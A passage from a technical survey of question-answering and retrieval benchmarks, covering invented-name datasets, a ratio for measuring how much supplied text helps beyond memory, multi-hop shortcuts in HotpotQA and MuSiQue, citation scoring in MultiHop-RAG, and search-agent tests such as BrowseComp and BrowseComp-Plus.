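People also tried to answer 100 of the questions before reading the articles. They got only 10 right, well below the 25 expected from guessing, so they must often have chosen "I do not know", which the form allowed. Li and colleagues take the result as confirmation that prior knowledge isn't enough, but the models had to pick an answer, and some of them also contain far more information than one person knows.

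The comparison supports the benchmark's main use. With the article, all the larger models score about 96%, so differences in background knowledge barely affect their scores. The open version is the better test of reading, because the article accounts for more than 70 of GPT-4o's 92 points.

### Invented names

Recent news is no longer new to models once developers train the next one on it. *NeoQA* (2025) avoids this problem by using generated news events, in which a language model has replaced the names of people, places and organisations with names that match no known real or fictional entity. A related method starts with real facts and replaces only the names.

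For *SynthWorlds*, Gu and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two versions of 6,290 documents. One version uses the real names. In the other, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Apart from the names, the sentences and the 1,200 questions are the same in both versions.

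Without documents, models scored about 20 F1 on the questions with real names and almost 0 on those with invented names. When models received ten documents, including all the necessary ones, the gap closed or reversed. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory sometimes interferes with a model's use of the text.

The gap returned when the system had to search for documents. With a single search, the gap for GPT-5 mini was 4 points wider than it had been without any documents. The retriever, which also relied on a language model, found fewer of the right documents when the names were invented. Replacing names therefore makes searching harder, as well as keeping the system from relying on memory.

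Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, found a small gap even when the text was supplied. They took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten versions of each text with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the texts consistent. For example, if nine injured and five dead made fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up.

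All nine models tested did worse on the altered texts, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Accuracy fell even on questions that didn't require reasoning, where the answer was stated in the text and changed with the names. The drop on those questions was 1.9 to 9.3 points, although it was statistically significant for only six models.

The models rarely repeated a memorized fact. On questions that required reasoning, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers about altered texts matched the real-world answer. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiar content helps models in a less direct way that they haven't identified. The altered texts may also be slightly less natural. This could explain why *SynthWorlds* found no such gap. Both of its versions came from the same generated text, whereas *MemoReason* compares altered texts with Wikipedia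 articles that the models had probably seen in training.

Accuracy was lowest when about half the names and numbers were replaced, and partly recovered when all of them were. A half-altered text may give a real person the wrong birth year, so the model has to choose between the text and its memory. That conflict is worth testing, but partial replacement doesn't remove memory from the test.

Researchers also need to check that the replacement worked. Huq and colleagues, who replaced names in questions from three datasets, ran 16 models without documents and report accuracies of 24% to 36%. They treat this as evidence that the models couldn't answer from memory. But the scores seem to be for choosing among three labels (answerable, unanswerable or conflicting), and each question appears once with each label, so a model that sees no documents would be right about a third of the time whatever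 it remembers. Comparing the models' answers with the reference answers would be a better check.

### Measuring what the text adds

Instead of trying to remove memory, researchers can measure it and subtract it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, proposes giving the same model the same questions under four conditions:

1. No evidence: the model sees only the question.
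2. Full text: it also sees the whole text, including the irrelevant parts.
3. Retrieved text: it sees only the parts that a retriever selected.
4. Isolated evidence: it sees only the gold passages.

The instructions and the scoring stay the same throughout. If S_none is the score without evidence, S_oracle the score with isolated evidence, and S_context the score with either the full or the retrieved text, then the share of the available gain that the model recovers is

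R = (S_context − S_none) / (S_oracle − S_none)

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with the full text, the only score an ordinary benchmark would report, and 0.80 with isolated evidence. Without any text, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50. The first therefore recovers (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 71% of the available gain, while the second recovers (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.80 − 0.50), or 33%.

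If isolated evidence always led to a correct answer, S_oracle would be 1 and R would equal the r calculated earlier for TriviaQA. Using the measured S_oracle avoids penalizing the system for questions it can't answer even from the gold passages alone. Correcting every score for guessing on a multiple-choice test doesn't change R, because the correction multiplies all the differences by the same factor.

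The ratio has no useful meaning when isolated evidence doesn't improve the score, because the denominator is then zero or negative. Xia calculates R for groups of similar questions, leaves out the groups where this happens, and averages the rest. On HotpotQA, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 groups for each of the first three models tested. All the removed groups contained questions that compare two things, and the models scored 70 to 78 F1 on them without any text. The average R therefore excludes many of the questions on which memory helps most.

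R is also too sensitive to small changes in S_context when S_oracle is only slightly higher than S_none. If S_none is 0.78 and S_oracle is 0.80, raising S_context from 0.79 to 0.80 raises R from 50% to 100%.

The score with isolated evidence also isn't an upper limit, because the annotated passages may leave out helpful text, such as a neighbouring sentence, another name for the same person, or a second statement of the same fact. On one dataset, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 97.5 F1 with retrieved text and 90.3 with isolated evidence. In such cases R exceeds 1, and Xia counts it as 1 in the averages.

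### Results for five open models

Xia tested Qwen 2.5 14B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B on three sets of questions. A program generated the first set, with texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. The other two came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most questions need facts from more than one place. The retriever used keyword search and returned three chunks. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the five models. The first four rows are F1 scores and the last two are percentages.

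| | Generated (200 questions) | HotpotQA (200) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0–2.2 | 24.1–35.2 | 18.6–31.4 |
| Full text | 51.4–72.9 | 64.9–74.4 | 47.2–62.5 |
| Retrieved text | 84.5–99.5 | 55.2–59.2 | 36.1–40.9 |
| Isolated evidence | 90.3–100 | 76.1–83.0 | 72.5–79.9 |
| R, full text | 52–76 | 72–91 | 37–61 |
| R, retrieved text | 84–100 | 54–64 | 22–38 |

Every model did better with retrieved text than with the full text on the generated questions, but worse on the other two sets, where three chunks often left out some of the necessary facts. Better retrievers and 16 chunks narrowed this gap for the three models tested with them, but they still did better with the full text. For Gemma on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the difference in R shrank to less than a point.

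Mistral had the highest HotpotQA score with the full text, 74.4, and Qwen 2.5 was just behind at 73.3. But Mistral scored 35.2 from memory, without any text, and Qwen only 24.1. With memory subtracted, Qwen recovered 91% of its available gain (R) and Mistral 81%. This doesn't make Qwen the better reader, since Mistral also scored higher with isolated evidence. Xia intends R for comparing conditions within one model, and Qwen's R fell to 85% in a larger run with 500 questions.

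A further test casts doubt on the results for the generated questions. Three of the models answered questions on generated texts of up to 32,000 tokens, with the evidence at ten different depths. Qwen 2.5 recovered 99.9% of the available gain from the full text at 4,000 tokens, 60% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000. Each of the last three percentages, multiplied by the text length, is about 5,000 tokens. In the longest texts, Qwen3 recovered the whole gain when the evidence was in the last tenth, half of it when the evidence was in the tenth before, and nothing when it was earlier.

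The scores would follow exactly this pattern if software had cut off all but the last 5,000 or so tokens before the models read the text. Xia reports setting the limit at 32,768 tokens and attributes the fall to the models, so the cut is only an inference from the numbers. But a model that struggles with long texts would rarely fail so abruptly at the same distance from the end. If there was a cut, the low scores with the full text reflect the missing input more than the models' ability to use the full text. The HotpotQA results are less open to this doubt, because the models recovered most of the available gain from the full text.

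The sample is also limited to five models with between 8 and 24 billion parameters, none of them a leading closed model. Newer and larger models have usually memorised more, which would raise S_none and leave less gain to measure. The method requires a dataset with marked gold passages, and Xia kept only questions whose evidence could be matched reliably to particular passages. This favours questions with clear-cut evidence over those whose evidence is ambiguous or appears in several places.

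## What changes when the answer has to be assembled from several documents?

Most of the questions discussed so far have their evidence in one place. A multi-hop question needs facts from two or more places, so a passage can be relevant, and even contain the answer, without providing all the evidence needed.

*Multi-Hop Paragraph Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Feldman and El-Yaniv, 2019) gives the example of a question about when the manager who recruited David Beckham managed Manchester United. A paragraph about the club's 1995–96 season says that Alex Ferguson had brought in young players, including Beckham. Another, about Ferguson, says that he managed the club from 1986 to 2013. The reader has to get Ferguson's name from the first paragraph and use it to find the dates in the second. The retriever's task is harder because the second paragraph doesn't mention Beckham, and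 without the first, any of the club's managers could be the right one.

### HotpotQA's two settings

The example comes from HotpotQA, a set of about 113,000 questions. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which linked to the other, and asked for a question that needed both paragraphs. These are called bridge questions because the linked article connects the two facts needed for the answer. Other workers wrote questions comparing two similar things, such as which of two basketball players had been on more teams. All the workers also marked the sentences that supported the answer.

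The dataset has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two gold paragraphs and eight others that a keyword search returned for the question. In the full wiki setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

Yang and colleagues tested one system, based on Clark and Gardner's reader, in both settings. It read ten paragraphs in each setting. In the full wiki setting, these were the top ten search results. The table gives its F1 on the development questions.

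| Text supplied | All questions | Bridge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | 58.3 | 59.1 | 55.1 |
| Top ten search results | 34.4 | 30.4 | 50.7 |

With only the two gold paragraphs, the system scored 63.6. Adding eight distractors therefore lowered the score by about 5 points, and no longer guaranteeing that the gold paragraphs were included lowered it by another 24.

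Nearly all of that second loss came from bridge questions. A comparison question usually names both things it compares, so one search can find both articles. Brehme and Jatowt call this parallel retrieval, as opposed to sequential retrieval, where the system must read one passage to know what to search for next.

Feldman and El-Yaniv's results fit this explanation. Their reader beat Yang and colleagues' by 7 F1 points in the distractor setting, but by only 2 with an ordinary keyword search of Wikipedia (36.6 to 34.4). For over 90% of questions, the search returned at least one of the two gold paragraphs among its top 32 results, but it often missed the other. They then built a retriever that searches a second time, using queries that combine the question with each of the best paragraphs from the first search. This raised F1 to 40.4.

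The retriever always searches twice because every HotpotQA question was written from two paragraphs. *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (2019) describes another system that does this and leaves deciding when to stop searching to future work. So even the full wiki setting gives the system information that a user wouldn't, namely how many facts it needs.

### Answering from one paragraph

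Yang and colleagues estimated that only about 6% of their questions could be answered from one of the two paragraphs. A year later, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, using a BERT model that could not combine paragraphs. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and estimated how likely each was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. The model scored 67.1 F1 in the distractor setting, when the best system on the leaderboard scored 69.8.

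People could do the same. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions but withheld the gold paragraph that didn't contain the answer. The students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for a group that saw all ten paragraphs.

One of the questions asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, and from another that bonobos were once called pygmy chimpanzees. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve. Like returning the only year in a SQuAD paragraph, this shortcut relies on the guarantee that the answer is in the text.

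Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what a reader needed to answer them:

- 27 needed both paragraphs.
- 35 needed only one because the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 contained a detail that the reader could ignore. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. The company had only one founder, so the shipbuilding is irrelevant.
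- 8 were ordinary questions about a single fact.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

Even without the weak distractors, 34% of these questions needed only one paragraph, far more than 6%. Part of the difference is that Yang and colleagues' sample included comparison questions, most of which the BERT model couldn't solve. The two groups also seem to have applied different standards. A reader can find the founder of Kaiser Ventures in one paragraph but needs the other to confirm that he was the shipbuilder.

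### Stronger distractors

Replacing weak distractors with better ones did not fully solve the problem, because retraining recovered most of the score that Min and colleagues' model lost. From the 50 paragraphs that best matched each question, they chose as distractors the eight that the model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after they retrained it on questions with distractors chosen in the same way. Restricting the distractors to the same type of subject as the gold paragraphs, such as people, lowered the original model's F1 further, to 40.7, but retraining raised it to 58.4.

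The first drop in scores therefore overstates how well the new distractors blocked the shortcut. Min and colleagues chose them to exploit one model's mistakes, and a retrained model could learn to avoid many of those mistakes while still reading one paragraph at a time.

Adding more distractors didn't solve the problem either. The model scored 53.1 when given 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two gold ones, and 39.1 when given only the retrieved paragraphs. The extra distractors lowered its score by 14 points, and removing the gold paragraphs lowered it by another 14.

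### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) concluded in *MuSiQue* that the questions themselves had to be built differently. They start by calculating that a model that gets each step of a question right with probability p gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. If the model can skip to the last step and still succeed with probability r, skipping gives it a better chance whenever r is greater than pᵏ. With p = 0.8, completing every step succeeds 64% of the time for two steps, 51% for three and 41% for four. A shortcut that works 60% of the time is therefore better for any question with more than two steps, and its advantage grows as steps are added.

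The aim was to make r small. Trivedi and colleagues built the dataset in seven steps:

1. They collected single-step questions and their paragraphs from five datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. They dropped any question that five trained models all got completely wrong, since its answer was probably an error.
2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question is a name that occurs in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, which leads to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
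3. They tested both halves of each pair for shortcuts. Models tried to answer the first question without any text. They also tried the second with the linking name blanked out ("Who succeeded ___?"), given its paragraph and nine distractors. If the models did well on either test, the pair was dropped. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed.
4. They joined the surviving pairs into chains of two to four questions.
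5. They divided the chains so that no single-step question, answer or gold paragraph from the training set appeared in the development or test sets.
6. They supplied 20 paragraphs with each chain. The distractors came from a search that used the chain's questions without the linking names, and the search covered only paragraphs that belonged to other single-step questions. A model therefore couldn't recognise a gold paragraph by its general style or subject.
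7. Crowdworkers turned each chain into one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Trivedi and colleagues then trained a model that could read only one selected paragraph. After the same amount of training on each dataset, it scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Human scores were much closer together, at 84.5, 83.2 and 78.0.

They also rebuilt the dataset without some of the steps. When they divided the questions at random instead of following step 5, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5. Without the shortcut tests in step 3, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2, but the comparison is rough because a program wrote the questions for that version. With distractors from all of Wikipedia, the one-paragraph model scored 41.7. Keeping the training material out of the test was thus the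 most effective protection.

The shortcut tests have the same weakness as Min and colleagues' distractors, because they remove only the shortcuts that particular models could find. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the tests on the finished development set, using models trained on the finished dataset, 21% of the second questions failed.

### The same question with a step missing

MuSiQue also has a version that uses the matched-pair design described earlier. The second copy of each question comes with 20 paragraphs that lack the answer to one of the steps. The model has to predict whether the paragraphs are sufficient and, if so, answer the question. If either prediction is wrong, it scores zero for the pair. Otherwise it gets its usual F1 on the answerable copy.

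On the test questions, the best model scored 52.3 F1 on the ordinary version and 34.8 on the paired one. The one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3. Some of this fall is due to the stricter scoring, since a model that guessed sufficiency at random would be right about both copies a quarter of the time. But random guessing would have left the one-paragraph model with about 9 points. It did worse because it often selects the same paragraph in both copies, and then it must make the same sufficiency prediction for both.

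The labels aren't perfect. One of the researchers checked by hand whether the text was sufficient in 50 examples, and agreed with the label in 45. Joren and colleagues' Gemini rater matched the labels far less often. It classified the text as insufficient for more than half of a sample of the answerable questions.

Researchers still often use only the easier version. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on training language models, reports scores on the 2,417 answerable development questions with the 20 paragraphs supplied, so its scores don't measure whether a model can detect a missing step.

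### Working out what is missing

HotpotQA and MuSiQue supply either all the evidence at once or none of it. People more often read something, notice that it leaves a question open, and look elsewhere. Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues (2020) built the *IIRC* (incomplete information reading comprehension) dataset around this situation.

Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph with at least ten links and wrote questions that needed both the paragraph and one or more of the linked articles. They could see the titles of those articles but not the text, so they couldn't borrow its wording. Other workers then followed the links and looked for the answers. For example, one worker asked in which country Thomas Bain attended seminars. The paragraph names the University of Geneva, and the linked article on the university gives the country, Switzerland.

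About 30% of the 13,441 questions turned out to have no answer in the linked articles. One asks which film Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer released first, but the article on the studio says only that it made more than 100 films in its first two years. The writers had wrongly guessed that the articles would answer these questions.

Ferguson and colleagues' system first chose which links to follow, then chose one passage from each linked article, and finally answered from those passages and the original paragraph. They replaced its choices with the correct ones, a stage at a time, and measured F1 on the test questions:

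- 31.1 when the system made all the choices
- 32.5 with the correct links
- 70.3 with the correct links and passages
- 88.4 for people

The system was good at choosing the right article. Its main difficulty was finding the right part of that article, which lowered its score by 38 points. That figure may be somewhat overstated, because unanswerable questions have no correct passage to supply, and the missing passage could have revealed that they were unanswerable.

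IIRC replaces SQuAD's guarantee with the guarantee that the first paragraph never contains the whole answer, so a system can follow links every time without checking whether it needs to. Ferguson and colleagues therefore added questions that need no links, taken from SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, until these made up a fifth of the training data. Without the guarantee in training, the system's F1 on the same IIRC development questions fell from 35.6 to 28.0, mainly because it missed a fifth of the links it needed, compared with 2% before.

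### Finding one fact and finding all of them

*MultiHop-RAG* (2024) brought multi-hop questions to tests of RAG systems. It has 609 news articles and 2,556 questions, most of which need evidence from two to four articles. Some compare companies, such as which of Netflix and Google reported higher revenue for 2023. Others concern the order of events or require an inference. The remaining 301, called null queries, have no answer in the articles and test whether a system invents one.

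Banerjee and colleagues used this collection for the comparison described earlier, in which language models did much better when given the right articles than when given search results. They cut the articles into 6,296 passages of 256 tokens and ranked the passages by similarity in meaning to each question. For the 2,255 questions that have answers, the table shows how often the top results contained at least one of the annotated facts and how often they contained all of them.

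| Passages retrieved | At least one fact (%) | Every fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 0 |
| 4 | 66 | 8 |
| 10 | 82 | 19 |
| 50 | 98 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 71 |

Ten passages contained all the evidence needed for fewer than one question in five, and for only 8% of the inference questions. They contained at least one relevant passage for four questions in five, so a developer who counted that as a success would overestimate how often ten passages were enough.

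Probability alone explains much of this gap. In a sample of 50 questions, the top ten passages contained about half of the individual facts. If a retriever finds each fact with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others, it finds at least one of two facts 75% of the time and both 25% of the time. For four facts, it finds at least one 94% of the time and all four 6% of the time. Questions that need several facts at once can therefore produce these results even if the retriever has no special weakness.

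Questions generated by a language model can hide the problem. Brehme and Jatowt's program writes questions from groups of similar passages and rejects any that a single passage can answer. When people checked 100 accepted questions based on HotpotQA's paragraphs, they judged 91% to be truly multi-hop. But a search that returned five passages found 91% of the relevant ones for the generated questions and 19% for HotpotQA's own. The program had chosen passages that were close to one another in meaning, so a search by meaning could easily find them together. (The 19% is surprisingly low, since Yang and colleagues' keyword search put 56% of the gold paragraphs in its top ten.)

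### Correct answers with correct citations

Banerjee and colleagues give credit only when an answer and its citations are both correct. The citations count as correct if they include every annotated line, even if they also include others.

In the long-text condition, the model received all the articles with annotated evidence plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens altogether. In the retrieval condition, it received between 4 and 200 passages from the search. The table shows the percentage of the 50 sampled questions that each model answered correctly, and the percentage for which it earned the joint point.

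| Text supplied | GPT-5: answer | GPT-5: joint | Claude Sonnet 4.5: answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5: joint | Gemini 3 Flash: answer | Gemini 3 Flash: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold articles and 20 others | 86 | 28 | 82 | 8 | 78 | 28 |
| 4 passages | 58 | 34 | 42 | 26 | 38 | 26 |
| 10 passages | 60 | 26 | 48 | 22 | 44 | 14 |
| 200 passages | 76 | 22 | 74 | 12 | 66 | 20 |

With the gold articles supplied, GPT-5 cited all the evidence for only a third of its correct answers, and Claude for a tenth.

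The joint scores with four passages look too high. GPT-5 earned the point on 17 of the 50 questions, although the retriever had found all the facts for only seven, so at least ten answers earned full marks on incomplete evidence. This can happen because a fact that the retriever missed has no line in the text, and the model doesn't have to cite it. Banerjee and colleagues write that only questions with complete evidence can score in this condition, but then GPT-5 could have earned at most seven points. Because the joint score is easier to earn after a poor search, it isn't a fair way to compare the two conditions.

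A missing citation doesn't always mean the model failed to read. In a two-fact version of their brandade test, Banerjee and colleagues also planted a sentence saying that the dish is made with cod. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the fact about the character 65% of the time and the fact about cod 21% of the time. A model that already knows what brandade is can answer without the sentence about cod, so it may have no reason to cite it.

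This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 cited each of the planted facts at least 95% of the time and still scored only 28% on the news questions. News articles often repeat one another, so some of its citations may have pointed to equally good lines that nobody had annotated. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the annotated evidence is complete. Someone would have to read the rejected citations to find out how often it is incomplete.

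### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

Banerjee and colleagues say in their paper's title that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading. Their figures largely support this for the three leading models' answers. With 200 passages, the retriever found every fact for 90% of the 50 questions. If the models had kept their long-text accuracy on those questions and failed the rest, they would have scored 77%, 74% and 70%. They actually scored 76%, 74% and 66%.

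The same calculation fails for ten passages, which contained all the evidence for 28% of these questions. It predicts scores of 22% to 24%, but the models scored 44% to 60%, so they must have answered many questions without all the evidence. Of the 50 questions, 37 compare things or ask about the order of events, and many of these probably have only two possible answers, so guessing would often succeed. Similar luck on the tenth of questions for which 200 passages lacked some evidence would raise the predictions for 200 passages by 3 to 5 points. That leaves a small loss that could be due to reading errors or chance.

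Reading ability matters more for weaker models. Banerjee and colleagues repeated the test with three open models and 200 questions. The smallest, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answered 48% correctly with the gold articles supplied, but only 28.5% with either ten or 200 passages. The larger set must have contained many more of the facts, yet the model's score did not improve. GLM-5.2's results were more like those of the leading models, at 88.5% with the gold articles, 52.5% with ten passages and 74% with 200 passages.

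Even when given every gold article, no model earned the joint point on more than 28% of the original 50 questions, so better retrieval would not fix the low joint scores. Either the models often fail to identify their evidence, or the annotations are too narrow to show when they succeed.

The design also limits the comparison between long texts and RAG. The long-text condition drew from roughly two dozen articles that were certain to include the right ones, while the retriever had to search all 609. The difference of 26 to 34 points between the gold articles and ten passages therefore includes the effect of having to find the articles. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this repeatedly. They say their results don't rank the two approaches, and they leave a test that gives both approaches the same articles to future work.

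Their test on research papers, described earlier, did include a matched comparison that gave the models either all eleven papers or three paragraphs retrieved from them. On the answerable questions, the five models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher with the whole papers. Although the questions and grading were different, the much smaller gap suggests that finding the right articles accounts for much of the difference on the news questions.

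In that test, unanswerable questions reversed the overall result for one model, GPT-5. On the 38 answerable questions, it scored higher with the whole papers (0.61) than with retrieved paragraphs grouped under their papers' titles and abstracts (0.55). But it did much worse with the whole papers on the 12 unanswerable questions (0.08 to 0.58), so its overall score was 0.48 with the whole papers and 0.55 with the retrieved paragraphs. With only a few paragraphs to read, it declined to answer more often, sometimes correctly and sometimes by mistake.

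Banerjee and colleagues removed the 301 null queries from MultiHop-RAG. *OMD-GraphRAG* (2026), which describes another retrieval system, also leaves them out, because the correct set of passages for such a query is empty and an ordinary retriever always returns something. That is a good reason to omit them when scoring a retriever, but a weaker one when scoring answers.

Null queries make up 12% of the full benchmark, too few to reverse the long text's lead over ten retrieved passages. Even if GPT-5 had declined to answer all of them with retrieved passages and none with the long text, it would still have scored 76% with the long text and 65% with ten passages. Under the same extreme assumption, retrieval would lead with 200 passages, 79% to 76%.

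The sample of 50 questions is small, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, with only 13 inference questions. The larger test with open models makes it unlikely that the advantage of having the gold articles is due to chance. More importantly, the researchers tried only one way of searching the news articles. They mention rewriting the query, combining keyword search with search by meaning, and reordering the results as possible improvements. Every search also used only the original question, although Feldman and El-Yaniv had shown in 2019 that a second search, informed by the first, finds evidence not named in the question.

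## Do tests of web-search agents still guarantee an answer?

Feldman and El-Yaniv's system always searched twice, whereas a search agent decides how many times to search. The agent is a language model connected to a search engine and a program that opens web pages. The model writes a query, looks at the results, opens pages that seem useful, and then either searches again or answers. Nobody supplies a passage, so the agent has to find the text and judge when it has read enough.

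Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, compare two agents whose code is public. The simpler one, Open Deep Research, writes a single query, opens the top result and answers from that page. The researchers' own version, ODR+, works in a loop:

1. It picks out the names, dates and other specific details in the question and writes smaller questions about them.
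2. It searches for one of these smaller questions, opens the pages that come up most often, and copies out the relevant facts.
3. It reviews all the facts collected so far, proposes an answer, rates its confidence and may add new questions.
4. It stops if it has an answer and its confidence isn't low, if it sees no reason to continue, or if it runs out of time or questions.

On 60 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark, ODR+ got six right. The simple agent and commercial research agents from Anthropic and Google got none right.

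### Questions written backwards from the answer

OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers, and the people who wrote them began with the answer. Allabadi and colleagues and *LakeQA* (2026), a paper on a later benchmark, describe the procedure:

1. The writer chose a person, place or thing as the answer.
2. The writer listed properties of it until only that answer fitted them all, and turned the list into a question.
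3. The writer confirmed that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and that existing models, including an early version of OpenAI's own research agent, could not find it.
4. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder.

The answer to one question is a short-lived television series of the 1990s. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was a Caribbean immigrant, and the father of a third worked in law enforcement for more than three decades. Each clue fits many people, so searching for any one clue is nearly useless. But checking the cast of a suggested series is fairly quick.

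The guarantee that an answer is present therefore still holds, but for the web instead of a passage. Allabadi and colleagues treat this as a requirement for any such benchmark: "we must also be certain that there is a solution". A BrowseComp score estimates the probability that an agent answers correctly, given that the web contains a single short answer. An agent can never raise its score by reporting that it found nothing, so to score well it should always name its best candidate.

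BrowseComp's question writers chose clues that a search engine would not match, whereas SQuAD's borrowed words from the paragraph. Their knowledge of the answer still helps the agent, which can check a candidate answer against the clues. An agent that has found a series with all three actors can be fairly sure that it should stop. Someone who wants to know a fact rarely has several independent ways to recognise it.

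The guarantee is also less secure than SQuAD's. SQuAD workers highlighted each answer in a fixed paragraph, but web pages can disappear. A BrowseComp writer could confirm that the chosen series fitted the clues but could hardly check every other series of the decade. The Chinese version, *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), uses the same backwards method and requires at least one authoritative web page to support each answer.

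### The same agent with different search tools

A score on the live web depends on the search engine as well as the agent, and search companies don't publish their ranking methods. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents, so the effects of the search engine and the agent can be separated.

The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and told it to find web pages that supported every clue. o3 returned no usable evidence for 124 questions, and the researchers could not download all the pages for another 137. Student annotators checked the remaining 1,005 questions. If the evidence was incomplete, they searched for at least 20 more minutes before giving up. They confirmed full evidence for 830 questions, about two-thirds of the original benchmark.

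Many of the losses were technical, so they don't show that a third of BrowseComp's questions have no answer. But questions most often failed the human check because annotators who already knew the answer could not assemble the proof. For those questions, the guarantee of an answer depends on the original writer's claim.

To add distractors, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected up to 100 Google results for each query. The final collection has 100,195 documents. Each search gives the agent the first 512 tokens of five documents.

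In the later version of *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) also tested the models without any search. The table draws on both versions and gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent | No search | Keyword search (BM25) | Learned search (Qwen3-Embed-8B) | All evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 | Not tested |
| o3 | 19.5 | 49.3 | 63.5 | Not tested |
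| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

Changing only the retriever more than doubled the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and added 14 points to GPT-5's. Two companies could therefore report very different BrowseComp scores for equally good agents if one company used a better search engine.

GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were 10 points apart when given all the evidence and 25 points apart with learned search. A test that supplies the text, as SQuAD does, would show only the smaller gap. Much of the difference comes from how the models search. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool, while GPT-4.1 searched about nine times and GPT-5 about 22 times. By Xia's formula, which subtracts the score without evidence, GPT-4.1 recovered 35% of the available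 gain with learned search and Qwen3-32B recovered 11%.

Repeated searching helped because the agents changed their queries, not merely because they saw more results. A single keyword search using the whole question found only 4.7% of the evidence in its top 100 documents. GPT-5 saw at most about 116 documents over its 23 keyword searches, but these included 61.7% of the evidence. With learned search, the single query found 47.7% and GPT-5 found 79.0%.

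Supplying the evidence removes the need to search, but it also removes the distractors and gives the model whole documents instead of their first 512 tokens. GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open complete documents during its search, so the short extracts explain some of its 58-point shortfall.

The way an agent reads can matter even more in a single long document. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, asked 51 questions about a 780-page financial report from an Indian state government. An agent that could search for exact text, view an outline and read any range of lines got 58.8% right. The same agent got 27.5% right when its only tool returned the chunks of text closest in meaning to its query. The financial report uses two units, one a hundred times larger than the other, and the heading that gives a figure's unit is typically 13 lines above the figure,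 so a chunk may not include it. However, a single keyword search did about as well as the better agent, so the advantage came more from matching exact words than from searching repeatedly.

A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues added almost 9.7 million documents and found that Qwen3-32B's score with learned search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its score with keyword search rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. They conclude that the small collection is adequate, but they tested the larger one with only two weak agents. GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service, which is between its scores with the two retrievers in the table.

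### High scores and prior knowledge

When BrowseComp came out, most systems scored below 10% and the best scored about 50%. A little over a year later, the software company CodingFleet listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 90.1% on its blog. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 in a category labelled "agentic search". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement calls the model state of the art on browsing.

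Some of this rise may reflect what models already know. GPT-5 answered 26.2% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus without searching, although BrowseComp's question writers had kept only questions that earlier models failed. Chen, Ma and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and o3 were trained on BrowseComp.

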